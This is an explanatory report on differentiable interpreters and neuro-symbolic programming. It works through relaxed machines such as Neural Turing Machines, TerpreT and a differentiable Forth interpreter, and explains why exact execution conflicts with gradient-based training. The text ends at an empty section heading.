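# Differentiable interpreters and neuro-symbolic programming: combining neural pattern recognition with exact symbolic execution

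## What it means to combine a neural network with a program

Neuro-symbolic programming is a branch of artificial intelligence research that combines neural networks with computer programs. A neural network learns from examples and can handle noisy data such as photographs or loosely worded text, but it makes mistakes in long computations that must be exact. A program computes exactly for as many steps as it needs, but a person normally has to write it, and it accepts only clean inputs of the kind its author planned for.

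Researchers have combined neural networks with programs in several ways. Some make the interpreter differentiable so that gradient descent can adjust the program itself. Others train a network to imitate a program's execution, use a network to turn raw data into symbols for a fixed program, or compile a program directly into a network's weights.

### Programs, states and interpreters

A program is a sequence of elementary instructions. While it runs it keeps a state, meaning all the values it is currently working with. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, write the simplest case as a chain of functions, where each one takes the state that the previous one left behind:

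$$s_1 = f_1(s_0), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_K = f_K(s_{K-1})$$

Here $s_0$ is the input and $s_K$ is the output. Most programs also loop and branch, so the machine that runs them has to track which instruction comes next. It stores that instruction's number in a part of the state called the instruction pointer (or program counter).

*Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes a small machine of this kind for processing lists. Its state consists of an instruction pointer, a few registers that hold one value each, and a larger block of memory. An instruction has four parts: the register to write to, the operation, and the two registers to read from. If registers 1 and 2 hold 4 and 5, the instruction (3, add, 1, 2) writes 9 into register 3, leaves the other registers unchanged, and moves the pointer to the next line.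 A jump instruction sets the pointer to another line, which is enough to build loops.

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries it out one instruction at a time. It treats that program as data, in this case a table with four entries per line, so a learning algorithm might be able to fill in the table from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Trying every table quickly becomes infeasible. With the 13 operations of Feser and colleagues' basic machine and, say, four registers, each line can take 832 forms, and a five-line program can take about 400 trillion.

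### Neural networks, gradients and softmax

A neural network is also a chain of functions, but its functions contain adjustable numbers called weights. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight moves a little, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the weights. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

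$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma \, L'(w_t)$$

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, and its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The squared error is $(2w-6)^2$, with derivative $4(2w-6)$. Starting from $w=1$ with step size $\gamma = 0.05$, the weight moves to 1.8, then 2.28, and approaches 3. The loss falls from 16 to 5.76 to about 2.1.

The same procedure works with billions of weights, while Blondel and Roulet estimate that search without derivatives can handle perhaps ten. But the procedure requires a useful derivative at every step between the weights and the loss, and a program's all-or-nothing choices, such as which instruction to run, have no useful derivative.

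The usual remedy is to replace the choice by a probability distribution over the options, which researchers call a relaxation. The standard tool is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores $u_1, \dots, u_M$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 5 the probabilities are nearly even (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), and at 0.1 the top option has a probability above 0.9999. No probability reaches exactly 0 or 1. Many systems therefore start training at a high temperature and lower it. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) lowers the temperature towards zero, so that soft mixtures of program symbols become nearly discrete choices.

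### Transformers

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers, each with two parts, then updates these vectors.

Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the similarity scores into probabilities with softmax, and returns the average of the values weighted by those probabilities. Blondel and Roulet describe this as a soft dictionary lookup, which returns a blend weighted towards the best matches instead of the one entry whose key matches. The feed-forward layer is a small network that works on each position separately.

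Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector that passes from layer to layer is a running total, much like the state of a program. In a language model, a mask stops each position from reading later ones. The final vector at the last position yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks the next token, appends it and runs again. The weight matrices have the same size whatever the length of the sequence, so a transformer can in principle process inputs longer than any in its training, though its outputs may be wrong.

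### The running task: adding two handwritten digits

The example throughout will be the task of adding two handwritten digits, given a photograph of each. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used this task, with images from the standard MNIST collection, to demonstrate a logic programming language that can call neural networks. The task is interesting because each training label gives only the sum. A picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 are labelled 8, but nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, writes the data as triples $(x_i, x_j, y_i + y_j)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their hidden labels.

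A network alone can attempt the task as classification. Manhaeve and colleagues trained an image network to sort pairs of digit images into the 19 possible sums, 0 to 18. It learned more slowly than their combined system and ended up less accurate. A second network, which processed the two images separately with shared weights, did better but still fell short of the combined system. The more basic problem is that such networks treat the 19 sums as unrelated categories. Adding two-digit numbers would require 199 categories and three-digit numbers 1,999, and training on single digits provides no examples of the extra ones.

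A program alone has the opposite problem. It can add numbers of any length with a few lines of code, but the input here is a grid of brightness values, and nobody has a good hand-written rule for deciding whether such a grid shows a 3.

A combined system gives the network and the program the jobs each can do. To add the digits shown in two images, for example, a network takes one image at a time and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and a fixed rule does the adding. If the network assigns 90% to the first digit being a 3 and 10% to an 8, and 100% to the second being a 5, the sum is 8 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. (A later section explains how the sums alone can train the network.) Manhaeve and colleagues trained such a system on single digits, then swapped in a rule for longer numbers and tested it on three-digit ones without further training. Accuracy dropped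 somewhat because misreadings accumulate. A network that reads one image correctly 99% of the time gets two images right about 98% of the time, and six images about 94%.

Researchers now use the task for more than its original purpose. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) uses the two-image version to compare programming tools. *Casper* (2026) uses a fully supervised version with sums of up to 1,024 digits. At that length, even a classifier that reads each digit with 99.9% accuracy would get every digit right only about 36% of the time.

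### Differentiable interpreters and their neighbours

A differentiable interpreter is an interpreter rewritten so that its output changes smoothly with the program it runs, which lets gradient descent adjust the program. Feser and colleagues do this by replacing every discrete value with a probability distribution and averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the operation on some line is "add" with probability 0.9 and "multiply" with probability 0.1, and the registers hold 3 and 4. The line produces 7 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. If the correct answer is 7, gradient descent raises the probability of "add". After training, keeping the most probable option at each choice produces an ordinary program, a step known as discretisation.

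A person can write part of the program and let training fill in the rest. Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) call this partial program a sketch in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*. In their sorting example, the programmer writes the loop over the list, and training determines what to do with each pair of neighbouring items.

Differentiable programming is a related idea that is easy to confuse with this one. Blondel and Roulet define it as a style of programming in which software can automatically compute derivatives through a whole program in order to tune the program's parameters. For example, if a simulation of a thrown ball has an unknown air resistance, gradient descent can find the resistance that best fits the measurements, but the simulation's code doesn't change. A differentiable interpreter is also a differentiable program, but its parameters represent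 another program, so the unknown is the code itself.

Feser and colleagues also distinguish differentiable interpreters from networks that learn procedures with the help of an external memory. In those networks a neural controller chooses each operation, so the procedure is stored in the weights and training produces no program text to inspect. The difference mattered in their experiments, where their models generalised from five examples but a controller-based network did not.

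Tool use is another approach, in which a language model can write a line of code, run it in an ordinary interpreter and read the result. Execution is exact, and no gradient passes through it. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method to write programs. One network predicts the next intermediate result the program should reach, a second writes code to reach it, and a normal interpreter runs that code before the next round. Both networks train on programs already broken into steps, so training doesn't require differentiating the interpreter.

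The term "neuro-symbolic AI" covers all of this and much more, including AlphaGo, the Go-playing system in which a tree search uses neural networks to evaluate positions, and language models paired with proof checkers. The digit-sum system above is also neuro-symbolic, but it is not a differentiable interpreter in the sense used here, because the addition rule is given and training adjusts only the digit reader.

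### Three kinds of generalisation

A trained network is usually tested on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data. Researchers who combine networks with programs usually promise more than success on such examples, and they use "generalises" for three different achievements.

One kind of generalisation, called length generalisation, is handling longer inputs to the same program than those seen in training. The digit-sum system does this when it trains on single digits and then adds three-digit numbers. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) use the term "productivity" for the equivalent in language, and test it by training on short sequences and evaluating on longer ones.

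Another is handling new programs in the same language. If the task changes from "add the two digits" to "output the larger digit", the combined system needs one new rule, while the 19-way classifier has to be trained again. For an interpreter, handling a new program means correctly running one it was not trained on, while for a system that writes programs, it means finding one.

The remaining kind is systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Hupkes and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy: someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) lists systematicity among the most common measures of compositional ability. To test it in the digit task, one could remove every training pair that shows a 3 next to an 8 but keep many 3s and 8s paired with other digits. The adding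 rule would still apply to the missing pairs, but a network that maps pairs directly to sums might get them wrong.

These categories overlap, because a new combination of instructions is also a new program. But a program can be new without containing any unfamiliar combination, so success on unseen programs drawn at random from the training distribution is weak evidence of systematicity. SCAN, a 2018 test in which networks translate simple navigation commands into actions, gave early evidence of this. According to Hupkes and colleagues, the networks of that time were almost perfect on a random split of the data but did very poorly when the test set had longer action sequences, or words they had seen only in isolation during training.

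In this report, length generalisation always refers to the length of the input. Shi and colleagues also have a test they call length generalisation, but length there means the number of parts in the program the system must write. Macfarlane and colleagues train on shifting a list by one to five places and test on shifts of six to ten. All their lists have 20 elements, so this tests generalisation to new programs rather than to longer inputs.

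### Precision and trainability

Two properties matter for judging each design. The first is precision, the degree to which a system, given a program and a symbolic input, returns exactly what the program prescribes, even after many steps. Precision is separate from perceptual accuracy. A system that misreads a 3 as an 8 and then correctly computes 8 + 5 = 13 has executed its program precisely but still got the answer wrong. *Casper* therefore measures both task accuracy, which is whether the output matches the true answer, and consistency, which is whether the predicted digits add up to the predicted output.

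Trainability is how well gradient descent finds a working solution from the available examples. It depends on how many examples training needs, how often it succeeds from a random start, and how much help it requires, such as labels for intermediate steps or a sketch that leaves little to learn. A hand-written addition program has perfect precision and nothing to train, while the 19-way classifier trains easily but has no guarantee of getting any sum right. Precision and trainability conflict, and explaining why requires the mechanics of a differentiable interpreter. Most of the designs in the following sections try to gain more of one without giving up too much of the other.

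## Making an interpreter differentiable

At each step, an ordinary interpreter goes to one line of the program, runs the operation on that line, reads two registers and writes to another. Making it differentiable means relaxing each of these all-or-nothing choices. Researchers developed the method between 2014 and 2017, starting with the choice of where to read and write in memory.

### Soft memory addressing

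Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached a memory to a neural network and trained the two together. The memory is a table of numbers with $N$ rows. At each step a network called the controller receives the next piece of input and outputs commands for reading and writing. An ordinary command would name one row. The controller instead gives every row $i$ a weight $w(i)$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and a read returns the weighted average of the rows:

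$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i} w(i)\,\mathbf{M}(i)$$

If row 1 holds (1, 0, 0) and row 2 holds (0, 1, 1), a read with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Moving a little weight from one row to the other changes the result a little, so the loss now has a derivative with respect to the address.

Writing takes two operations. The controller outputs an erase vector $\mathbf{e}$ and an add vector $\mathbf{a}$, and every row changes in proportion to its weight (the products work element by element):

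$$\mathbf{M}_{t}(i) = \mathbf{M}_{t-1}(i)\,[\mathbf{1} - w(i)\,\mathbf{e}] + w(i)\,\mathbf{a}$$

Suppose a row holds (1, 0, 1) and has weight 0.9, the erase vector is all ones, and the add vector is (0, 1, 1). The row becomes (0.1, 0.9, 1). A weight of 1 would replace the row with the add vector, as a write does on a normal computer, and a weight of 0 would leave it unchanged.

The controller can choose its weights in two ways. One is to output a key and compare it with every row, which is the same calculation as attention in a transformer. This works when the controller knows roughly what it is looking for. It doesn't suit a task like multiplying $x$ by $y$, where the two variables could hold anything and only their locations matter. The machine can therefore also move its previous weights along the table. The controller outputs a distribution $s$ over the allowed moves, such as one row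 back, none, or one row forward, and the new weights are

$$\tilde{w}(i) = \sum_{j} w(j)\, s(i-j)$$

with row numbers wrapping around at the end of the table.

This second method blurs the weighting. If the controller gives the correct move a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring move 0.1, a weighting on a single row spreads over three. After ten such moves, only about 29% of the weight is on the correct row. To counter this, the controller also outputs a number $\gamma \geq 1$. The machine raises each weight to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\gamma = 2$, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

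Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 it repeated one vector, which pushed everything after it one place back. An LSTM, a standard network with no separate memory, failed soon after length 20. The memory weights showed that the machine wrote the vectors to successive rows, returned to the first row, and read the rows in order. The machine was also trained to copy a sequence a given number of times, up to ten. When asked for more than ten copies, it kept copying but did not stop after the right number.

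The copying procedure existed only in the controller's weights, so Graves and colleagues had to infer it by observing the memory. The 2016 interpreters applied the same weighted averaging to the program itself, so that training would produce a program people could print.

### Relaxing one instruction

In the earlier example, a line is 90% ADD and 10% MULTIPLY, and the registers hold 3 and 4. The simplest way to blend the two instructions is to average their results, which gives $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 12 = 7.5$. Neither instruction produces 7.5, and if a later line uses the number as a memory address, there is no row 7.5 to read. Averaging can also make a mixture look correct when neither instruction is. An even mixture of ADD and MULTIPLY gives 9.5, so it would exactly fit a training example with the answer 9.5.

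The alternative is again to keep 7 and 12 as separate possibilities, each with its own probability. Each number is the output of an actual instruction, and later lines can process them separately.

Now suppose the correct answer is 12. A suitable loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the machine gives to the correct answer:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{MUL}} = -\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$$

The two probabilities come from a softmax over two adjustable scores, or logits, $u_{\text{ADD}}$ and $u_{\text{MUL}}$. For this combination of softmax and loss, the derivatives are

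$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{\text{MUL}}} = p_{\text{MUL}} - 1 = -0.9, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{\text{ADD}}} = p_{\text{ADD}} = 0.9$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the MULTIPLY score and lowers the ADD score. With a step size of 1, the probability of MULTIPLY rises from 0.10 to 0.40, then 0.69, then 0.81. Discretising after the second step would already select MULTIPLY.

### A full step of a relaxed machine

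Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, apply this idea to a complete small machine that handles the integers from 0 to $M-1$ and has $R$ registers. In the relaxed version, each register $i$ holds a probability distribution $\mathbf{r}_i over those integers, and the instruction pointer is a distribution $\mathbf{c}$ over the lines of the program. The program consists of four tables of probabilities, with one column per line, which give the instruction, the first and second registers to read, and the register to write to.

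The machine first fetches its command by averaging the columns according to the pointer:

$$\mathbf{e} = W_e\,\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{a} = W_a\,\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{b} = W_b\,\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{o} = W_o\,\mathbf{c}$$

If the pointer is 80% on a line that says ADD and 20% on a line that says MULTIPLY, the machine runs a mixture of 0.8 ADD and 0.2 MULTIPLY. It then reads the two arguments as mixtures of the registers:

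$$\mathbf{arg}_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{R} a_i\,\mathbf{r}_i, \qquad \mathbf{arg}_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{R} b_i\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

Next it runs every instruction in the language. For instruction $k$, which computes the function $g_k$, the probability of the result $v$ is the total probability of all the pairs of arguments that lead to it:

$$\text{out}_k(v) = \sum_{i,j} \text{arg}_1(i)\;\text{arg}_2(j)\;\mathbb{1}[\,g_k(i,j) = v \bmod M\,]$$

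The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The machine blends these results using the instruction probabilities, and writes the blend to each register in proportion to that register's probability of being the target:

$$\mathbf{out} = \sum_k e_k\,\mathbf{out}_k, \qquad \mathbf{r}_i \leftarrow (1-o_i)\,\mathbf{r}_i + o_i\,\mathbf{out}$$

The last thing to update is the pointer. It normally moves down one line, but the machine has an instruction called JEZ ("jump if equal to zero"), which goes to the line named by its second argument if its first argument is 0. The probability of a jump is the probability that the instruction is JEZ times the probability that the first argument is 0, and the pointer splits accordingly:

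$$q = e_{\text{JEZ}}\;\text{arg}_1(0), \qquad \mathbf{c} \leftarrow (1-q)\,\text{next}(\mathbf{c}) + q\,\mathbf{arg}_2$$

Here $\text{next}(\mathbf{c})$ is the old pointer moved down one line. Suppose it is certain that the pointer is on line 5 and that line 5 contains a JEZ with line 2 as its target, and the register it tests is 0 with probability 0.3. The new pointer then has probability 0.7 on line 6 and 0.3 on line 2, and the machine's next step is a blend of those two lines.

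The machine reads from memory as the Neural Turing Machine does, taking an average of the memory cells weighted by the distribution over addresses. It also adds up the probability that the program has already ended and halts when the total passes a threshold.

Every formula above consists of sums and products, so the chain rule can carry a gradient from the final memory back through all the steps to the four tables. If every distribution puts all its probability on one option, the formulas compute exactly what the ordinary machine would. They require more computation, however, because each two-argument instruction involves every pair of possible arguments, which means 1,024 pairs for 32 possible values and a million for 1,000.

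The relaxed machine also gets some probabilities wrong, because it stores a separate distribution for each register and treats them as independent. Suppose a register holds 7 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1, and the next line adds the register to itself. The result should be 14 with probability 0.9 or 24 with probability 0.1. But the formula for $\text{out}_k$ treats the two reads of the register as independent, so it gives 14 with probability 0.81, 24 with probability 0.01, and 19, which no ordinary run of the program could produce, with probability 0.18.

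### A language for describing interpreters

Writing out such formulas by hand for every new machine is slow, and small changes to the machine can affect how well training works. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) therefore provides a Python-like language in which a researcher describes an interpreter once, and software derives the relaxed version. The researcher declares each unknown part of the program as a `Param` and each value that appears while the program runs as a `Var`. Both take integer values from 0 to $N-1$, so the software can write out a finite list of probabilities for each. Loops must have a fixed maximum length for the same reason.

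Their smallest example is a tape of five cells, each 0 or 1. The first two cells are the input, and a rule fills in each later cell from the two cells before it. The unknown program is this rule, a table with one entry for each of the four possible pairs. In the relaxed version, each entry is the probability of writing a 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 after 0,0; 0.9 after 0,1; 0.8 after 1,0; and 0.2 after 1,1. Starting from 0,1, the discretised rule fills the tape with 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The relaxed machine gives the third cell a 0.9 chance of being 1, the fourth 0.26, and the last only 0.61, although every entry of the table is at least 80% certain. If someone drew a table at random with these probabilities and ran it normally, the last cell would be 1 about 76% of the time. The 15-point difference comes from the same independence assumption, because the relaxed machine treats each use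 of the table as a fresh draw.

Gaunt and colleagues also described much larger machines in the language, including a Turing machine, Boolean circuits and an assembly language. Their Basic Block model is based on the intermediate code that compilers use. Each block contains an instruction and its registers, a register to test for 0, and the numbers of the blocks to go to if the register is 0 or if it isn't. All of these are parameters, so training has to find the branches and loops as well as the arithmetic. A researcher who already knows part of the program can fix the parameters for that part and let training find the rest.

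Conventional search software can also use the same description to look for a discrete program directly, and it did better than gradient descent in the team's own tests.

### Starting from a working program

Bunel and colleagues noted that relaxed machines of this kind often need many random restarts before training succeeds. Their system instead starts from a program that already works, compiles it into the four tables, and uses gradient descent to make it faster on the data it will process.

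The running example is a program that finds the $k$-th element of a linked list, where each element stores the memory address of the next one. In general, the program must follow $k$ links. But if all the lists it receives in practice are stored in order in memory, it could calculate the address directly and finish in the same number of steps for any $k$. A normal compiler can't make this change, because it would break the program on other lists.

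Compilation needs no learning. The general list program compiles to ten elementary instructions that use seven registers. Each instruction fills one column in each table, with a 1 for the option it uses and 0 elsewhere. Constants go into extra registers, whose starting values are also adjustable. The pointer must be able to hold every line number, so the largest integer in the machine must exceed the length of the program.

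The loss has four parts. The first compares the final memory with the correct answer. The other three penalise reaching the maximum number of steps, each step taken before the program stops, and stopping while the memory is still wrong. Without these three penalties, nothing would push the program to finish early.

The idea of compiling programs into networks was already old in 2016, but the earlier compilers turned each elementary step into a group of neurons with precisely set weights, and after a gradient step those neurons would no longer have performed a valid operation. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) credits Bunel and colleagues with the first trainable version. They reported a high success rate in adapting simple general algorithms to particular kinds of data. This is narrower than discovering a program, since a person supplies a correct one at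 the start, and the tuned version only has to be right on inputs like those in the training data.

### Leaving blanks in a Forth program

Bošnjak and colleagues wrote program sketches, which are partly complete programs, in Forth. Forth instructions take their inputs from a stack, a pile of values where the last one added is the first removed. A Forth machine has a data stack, a second stack that mostly keeps track of where to return after a subroutine, a block of general memory, and a program counter.

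Their relaxed machine applies every instruction in the program to the entire current state, and then averages the resulting states according to the program counter:

$$\mathbf{S}_{n+1} = \sum_{i} c_i\, \mathbf{w}_i(\mathbf{S}_n)$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that the counter is on instruction $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is what that instruction does to the state. Bunel and colleagues' machine mixes the instruction and its registers separately, so it can combine the operation from one line with the registers from another. Averaging whole states avoids this, but each step has to run every instruction in the program. To save time, the system merges any sequence of instructions without a branch into a single step, and for simple if-statements it computes both sides and blends the results.

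The relaxed comparison is cruder. To decide whether one number is greater than another, the machine compares the averages of their distributions. A value that is equally likely to be 0 or 9 has an average of 4.5, so the machine treats it as greater than 4 with probability 1, when the true probability is one half.

The blanks, called slots, are small neural networks. The programmer specifies which values a slot can see and what sort of action it can take. The sorting sketch follows bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The team tried two versions of the slot. In the Compare sketch, the slot sees the top two values on the stack and chooses whether to swap them. In the Permute sketch, the slot sees the same two values but can put them and the loop counter in any order, so it has more to learn.

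The table shows accuracy on lists of 64 digits after training on much shorter lists. Seq2Seq is an ordinary network that reads the whole list and writes out an answer.

| Length of training lists | Seq2Seq | Permute sketch | Compare sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 7.8% | 20.7% |

Each sketch learned from only 256 examples. The perfect scores are due in large part to the programmer, whose hand-written loops already handle lists of any length and leave the slot only one local decision to learn. The system also rounded each value in memory to a definite digit during testing, so errors could not build up. Surprisingly, training on slightly longer lists made the result far worse (last row), because sorting four items takes 120 steps on this machine and the gradient became unstable over so many steps.

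Addition was easier because its runs are shorter. The sketch contains the schoolbook method of adding column by column, but leaves blank what to do in each column. The slots take two digits and a carry (200 possible cases) and output a digit and a new carry. One version, trained only on pairs of single digits, added 32-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. A looser version, which writes its results directly onto the stack, reached 99.5% with the same training and 100% with longer training examples. Seq2Seq stayed at 15% or below on 32-digit numbers.

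The third test used arithmetic word problems, such as how many roses a florist has after starting with 50, selling 15 and picking 21 more. A recurrent network reads the text, and its outputs go into the Forth machine's memory. The sketch has four slots, which determine the order of the three numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and the second operation, giving 192 possible calculations. Training used only the final answers, not formulas, and the gradient passed through the Forth machine into the reading network.

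The system answered 96.0% of the 200 test questions correctly. An ordinary network trained to predict formulas, which needs a labelled formula for each problem, got 95.0%, or two fewer questions, and a version of it trained with extra generated data got 98.5%. More interestingly, the system learned about as well as the other two from less information.

### Learned functions shared between tasks

In the word-problem system, a neural network outside the program feeds data into it. *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*, a 2017 paper by Alexander Gaunt, Marc Brockschmidt, Nate Kushman and Daniel Tarlow, extends TerpreT so that a program can call neural networks as functions. Training then has to find the program and the networks' weights at the same time.

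One set of tasks is close to the digit-sum example. The input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and each task is to compute a different sum, such as the top row or the left column. The only label is the total. The unknown program controls how to move around the grid, when to call a network on the current image, and what to do with the results. Every task in the set needs a digit reader, so the system keeps its networks in a library that all the programs share. A new task can then use a reader trained on earlier tasks, and its examples improve that reader for the earlier tasks too.

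In the experiments, this design transferred knowledge to new tasks better than the comparison networks did. Each task has its own program and only the functions are shared, whereas a single large network mixes the two together. This limits the damage that training on a new task can do to old ones but doesn't eliminate it, because changing a shared function affects every program that calls it.

### A Scheme interpreter with exact branches

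The designs described so far come from the first few years of this research, and their programs were all very short. A much more capable interpreter, based on a different principle, appeared in June 2026. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) starts from an interpreter for Scheme, a small dialect of the Lisp programming language, that is itself a 288-line Scheme program. Sheneman's compiler turns this interpreter into a computation that PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, can differentiate. The interpreter then accepts other Scheme programs as data, including ones with recursion, lists and functions that take functions as arguments. The numerical constants in those programs can be adjustable parameters.

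In normal operation, the interpreter runs one definite operation at a time, not a mixture of instructions. It chooses the operation from the program text and the exact type label that each value carries. The condition of an if-statement is either true or false, and only the chosen side affects the result. PyTorch records the arithmetic as the program runs and differentiates it. Execution is therefore as precise as ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Sheneman proves that the gradients are correct for almost all values of the constants. The exceptions are the isolated values at which a branch flips.

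A correct gradient can still be useless for learning a constant that appears only in a condition. Sheneman tested a program that multiplies its input $x$ by $\beta$ if $x$ is less than $\alpha$, and by $\gamma$ otherwise. Moving the threshold $\alpha$ slightly changes no output unless it passes one of the training inputs, so the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero everywhere except at those inputs, where the output jumps. In ten runs starting from $\alpha = 0$, $\alpha$ never moved, although its correct value was 1. In another test, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ started at their correct values, and $\alpha$ started at 21 different values between −2 and 4. Each time, $\alpha$ ended where it started. Training can still adjust a constant in a condition if the program also uses it in a calculation on the chosen branch.

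Gradient descent did well, however, at fitting constants in ordinary calculations. On six small programs with one to three unknown constants, it recovered a good fit in all 60 runs. Estimating each derivative by nudging the constants succeeded in 50 runs, and an evolutionary search in 27. A larger test used real sea-surface temperatures to fit a forecasting model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The fitting criterion is a 17-line Scheme program, and the largest version of the model has 611 adjustable numbers. Gradient descent found stable models, while a search without gradients failed on the same criterion. In forecasts of later years, a version with 156 adjustable numbers had a correlation with the real temperature index of 0.90 three months ahead and 0.51 a year ahead. The standard method in climate science had correlations of 0.91 and 0.48.

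A hand-written PyTorch version of any one of these programs would give the same gradients. In the six-program test, an interpreter that Sheneman wrote directly in PyTorch converged just as well and ran far faster. The compiled interpreter's advantage is that it accepts any new program in its version of Scheme without further work. But when Sheneman used it to search over many candidate programs, it was about 25 times slower than compiling each candidate separately.

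Sheneman also tested whether gradients could choose the structure of a program. Each target was a formula with an unknown constant and two unknown operations, each chosen from eight options such as add, multiply or sine. For this experiment the interpreter did use a relaxation, mixing the options by softmax with added random noise and a temperature that fell from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Gradient descent found the right pair of operations in 26 of 240 attempts, or 10.8%. Random guessing succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, an evolutionary search in 82.9%, and trying all 64 pairs in 100%. Each gradient descent attempt took over 11 minutes, while trying all the pairs took about a hundredth of a second. When gradient descent found the right pair, it fitted the constant slightly more accurately than the exhaustive search did.

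In this system, gradient descent learns constants well but structure poorly, so Sheneman's larger experiments leave the structure to a language model. The model proposes and edits Scheme programs, gradient descent fits each program's constants, and the search keeps the programs that forecast best. To test whether this finds the right structure, Sheneman generated artificial battery data from a known law in which capacity falls slowly and then drops sharply. The search started from a smooth formula that cannot produce such a bend and found the form of the true law in two of three independent runs. On data from 117 real lithium-ion cells, the best program predicted late-life capacity from early data with an error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the best hand-written model. Replacing gradient descent with a gradient-free search, for the same programs and the same computing time, made the errors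 9 to 27 times larger.

In influenza forecasting, by contrast, an evolved program and a standard epidemic model had the same error on a later flu season, 0.0181, after Sheneman gave each 300 steps of gradient descent. The evolved program had seemed better during the search, which gave each program only 60 steps.

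## Why precise execution and useful gradients conflict

The argument that exact execution conflicts with gradient descent has four premises. A discrete program's output stays constant or jumps as its choices change, so it provides no gradient. Relaxing those choices provides one, but the machine then runs a mixture of programs. The mixture's errors grow with the number of steps. Sharpening the mixture until it is almost a single program makes the gradient shrink again. All four premises are roughly right, but each has exceptions, and most training methods in this field rely on one of those exceptions.

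### Choices have no slope

Suppose a line of a program runs whichever of ADD and MULTIPLY has the higher score, and the registers hold 3 and 4. With scores of 0.5 for ADD and 1.2 for MULTIPLY, the output is 12. Raising the ADD score to 0.8 or 1.1 leaves the output at 12, and once the score passes 1.2 the output jumps to 7. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and does not exist at the jump, so gradient descent never moves the score.

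Precise execution conflicts with useful gradients for a program's structure and branches, but not for every number in it, since Sheneman's exact interpreter still gave useful gradients for constants in ordinary calculations. The conflict is also specific to gradient descent, because a search that tries whole alternatives doesn't need gradients.

### A mixture can fit data that no single program fits

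If one training example maps the inputs 1 and 3 to 4, and another maps 3 and 4 to 12, ADD is right only on the first and MULTIPLY only on the second. An even mixture of the two gives each correct answer a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 per example, while either operation alone has an infinite loss on the example it gets wrong. Training will therefore settle on the mixture, and discretising it yields a program that fails one example. Kim (2026) calls this hedging in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*.

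Discretising a relaxed network can cause a large error even when every choice is nearly certain. Gerlach (2026) proved this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* for networks in which each node chooses one logical operation. For a numerical version of the proof, suppose the correct output is 10 and the network adds up the outputs of 1,000 nodes. Each node chooses the constant 0 with probability 0.99 and the constant 1 with probability 0.01. In the relaxed network every node outputs 0.01, so the total is exactly 10. Discretisation picks the most probable option at each node, so every node outputs 0 and the total is 0. A discrete network in which exactly ten nodes output 1 would be correct, but this method does not find it. With more nodes, the probability of choosing 1 can shrink while the relaxed total stays at 10, so each choice becomes more certain but the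 error is just as large.

The construction is artificial, but it rules out any guarantee that depends only on how confident the individual choices are. Gerlach also measured confidence in trained networks using entropy, which is zero when a distribution puts all its probability on one option and largest when it spreads it evenly. The entropy of a node's choice was only weakly related to the damage from discretising that node, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer.

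### Small errors over many steps

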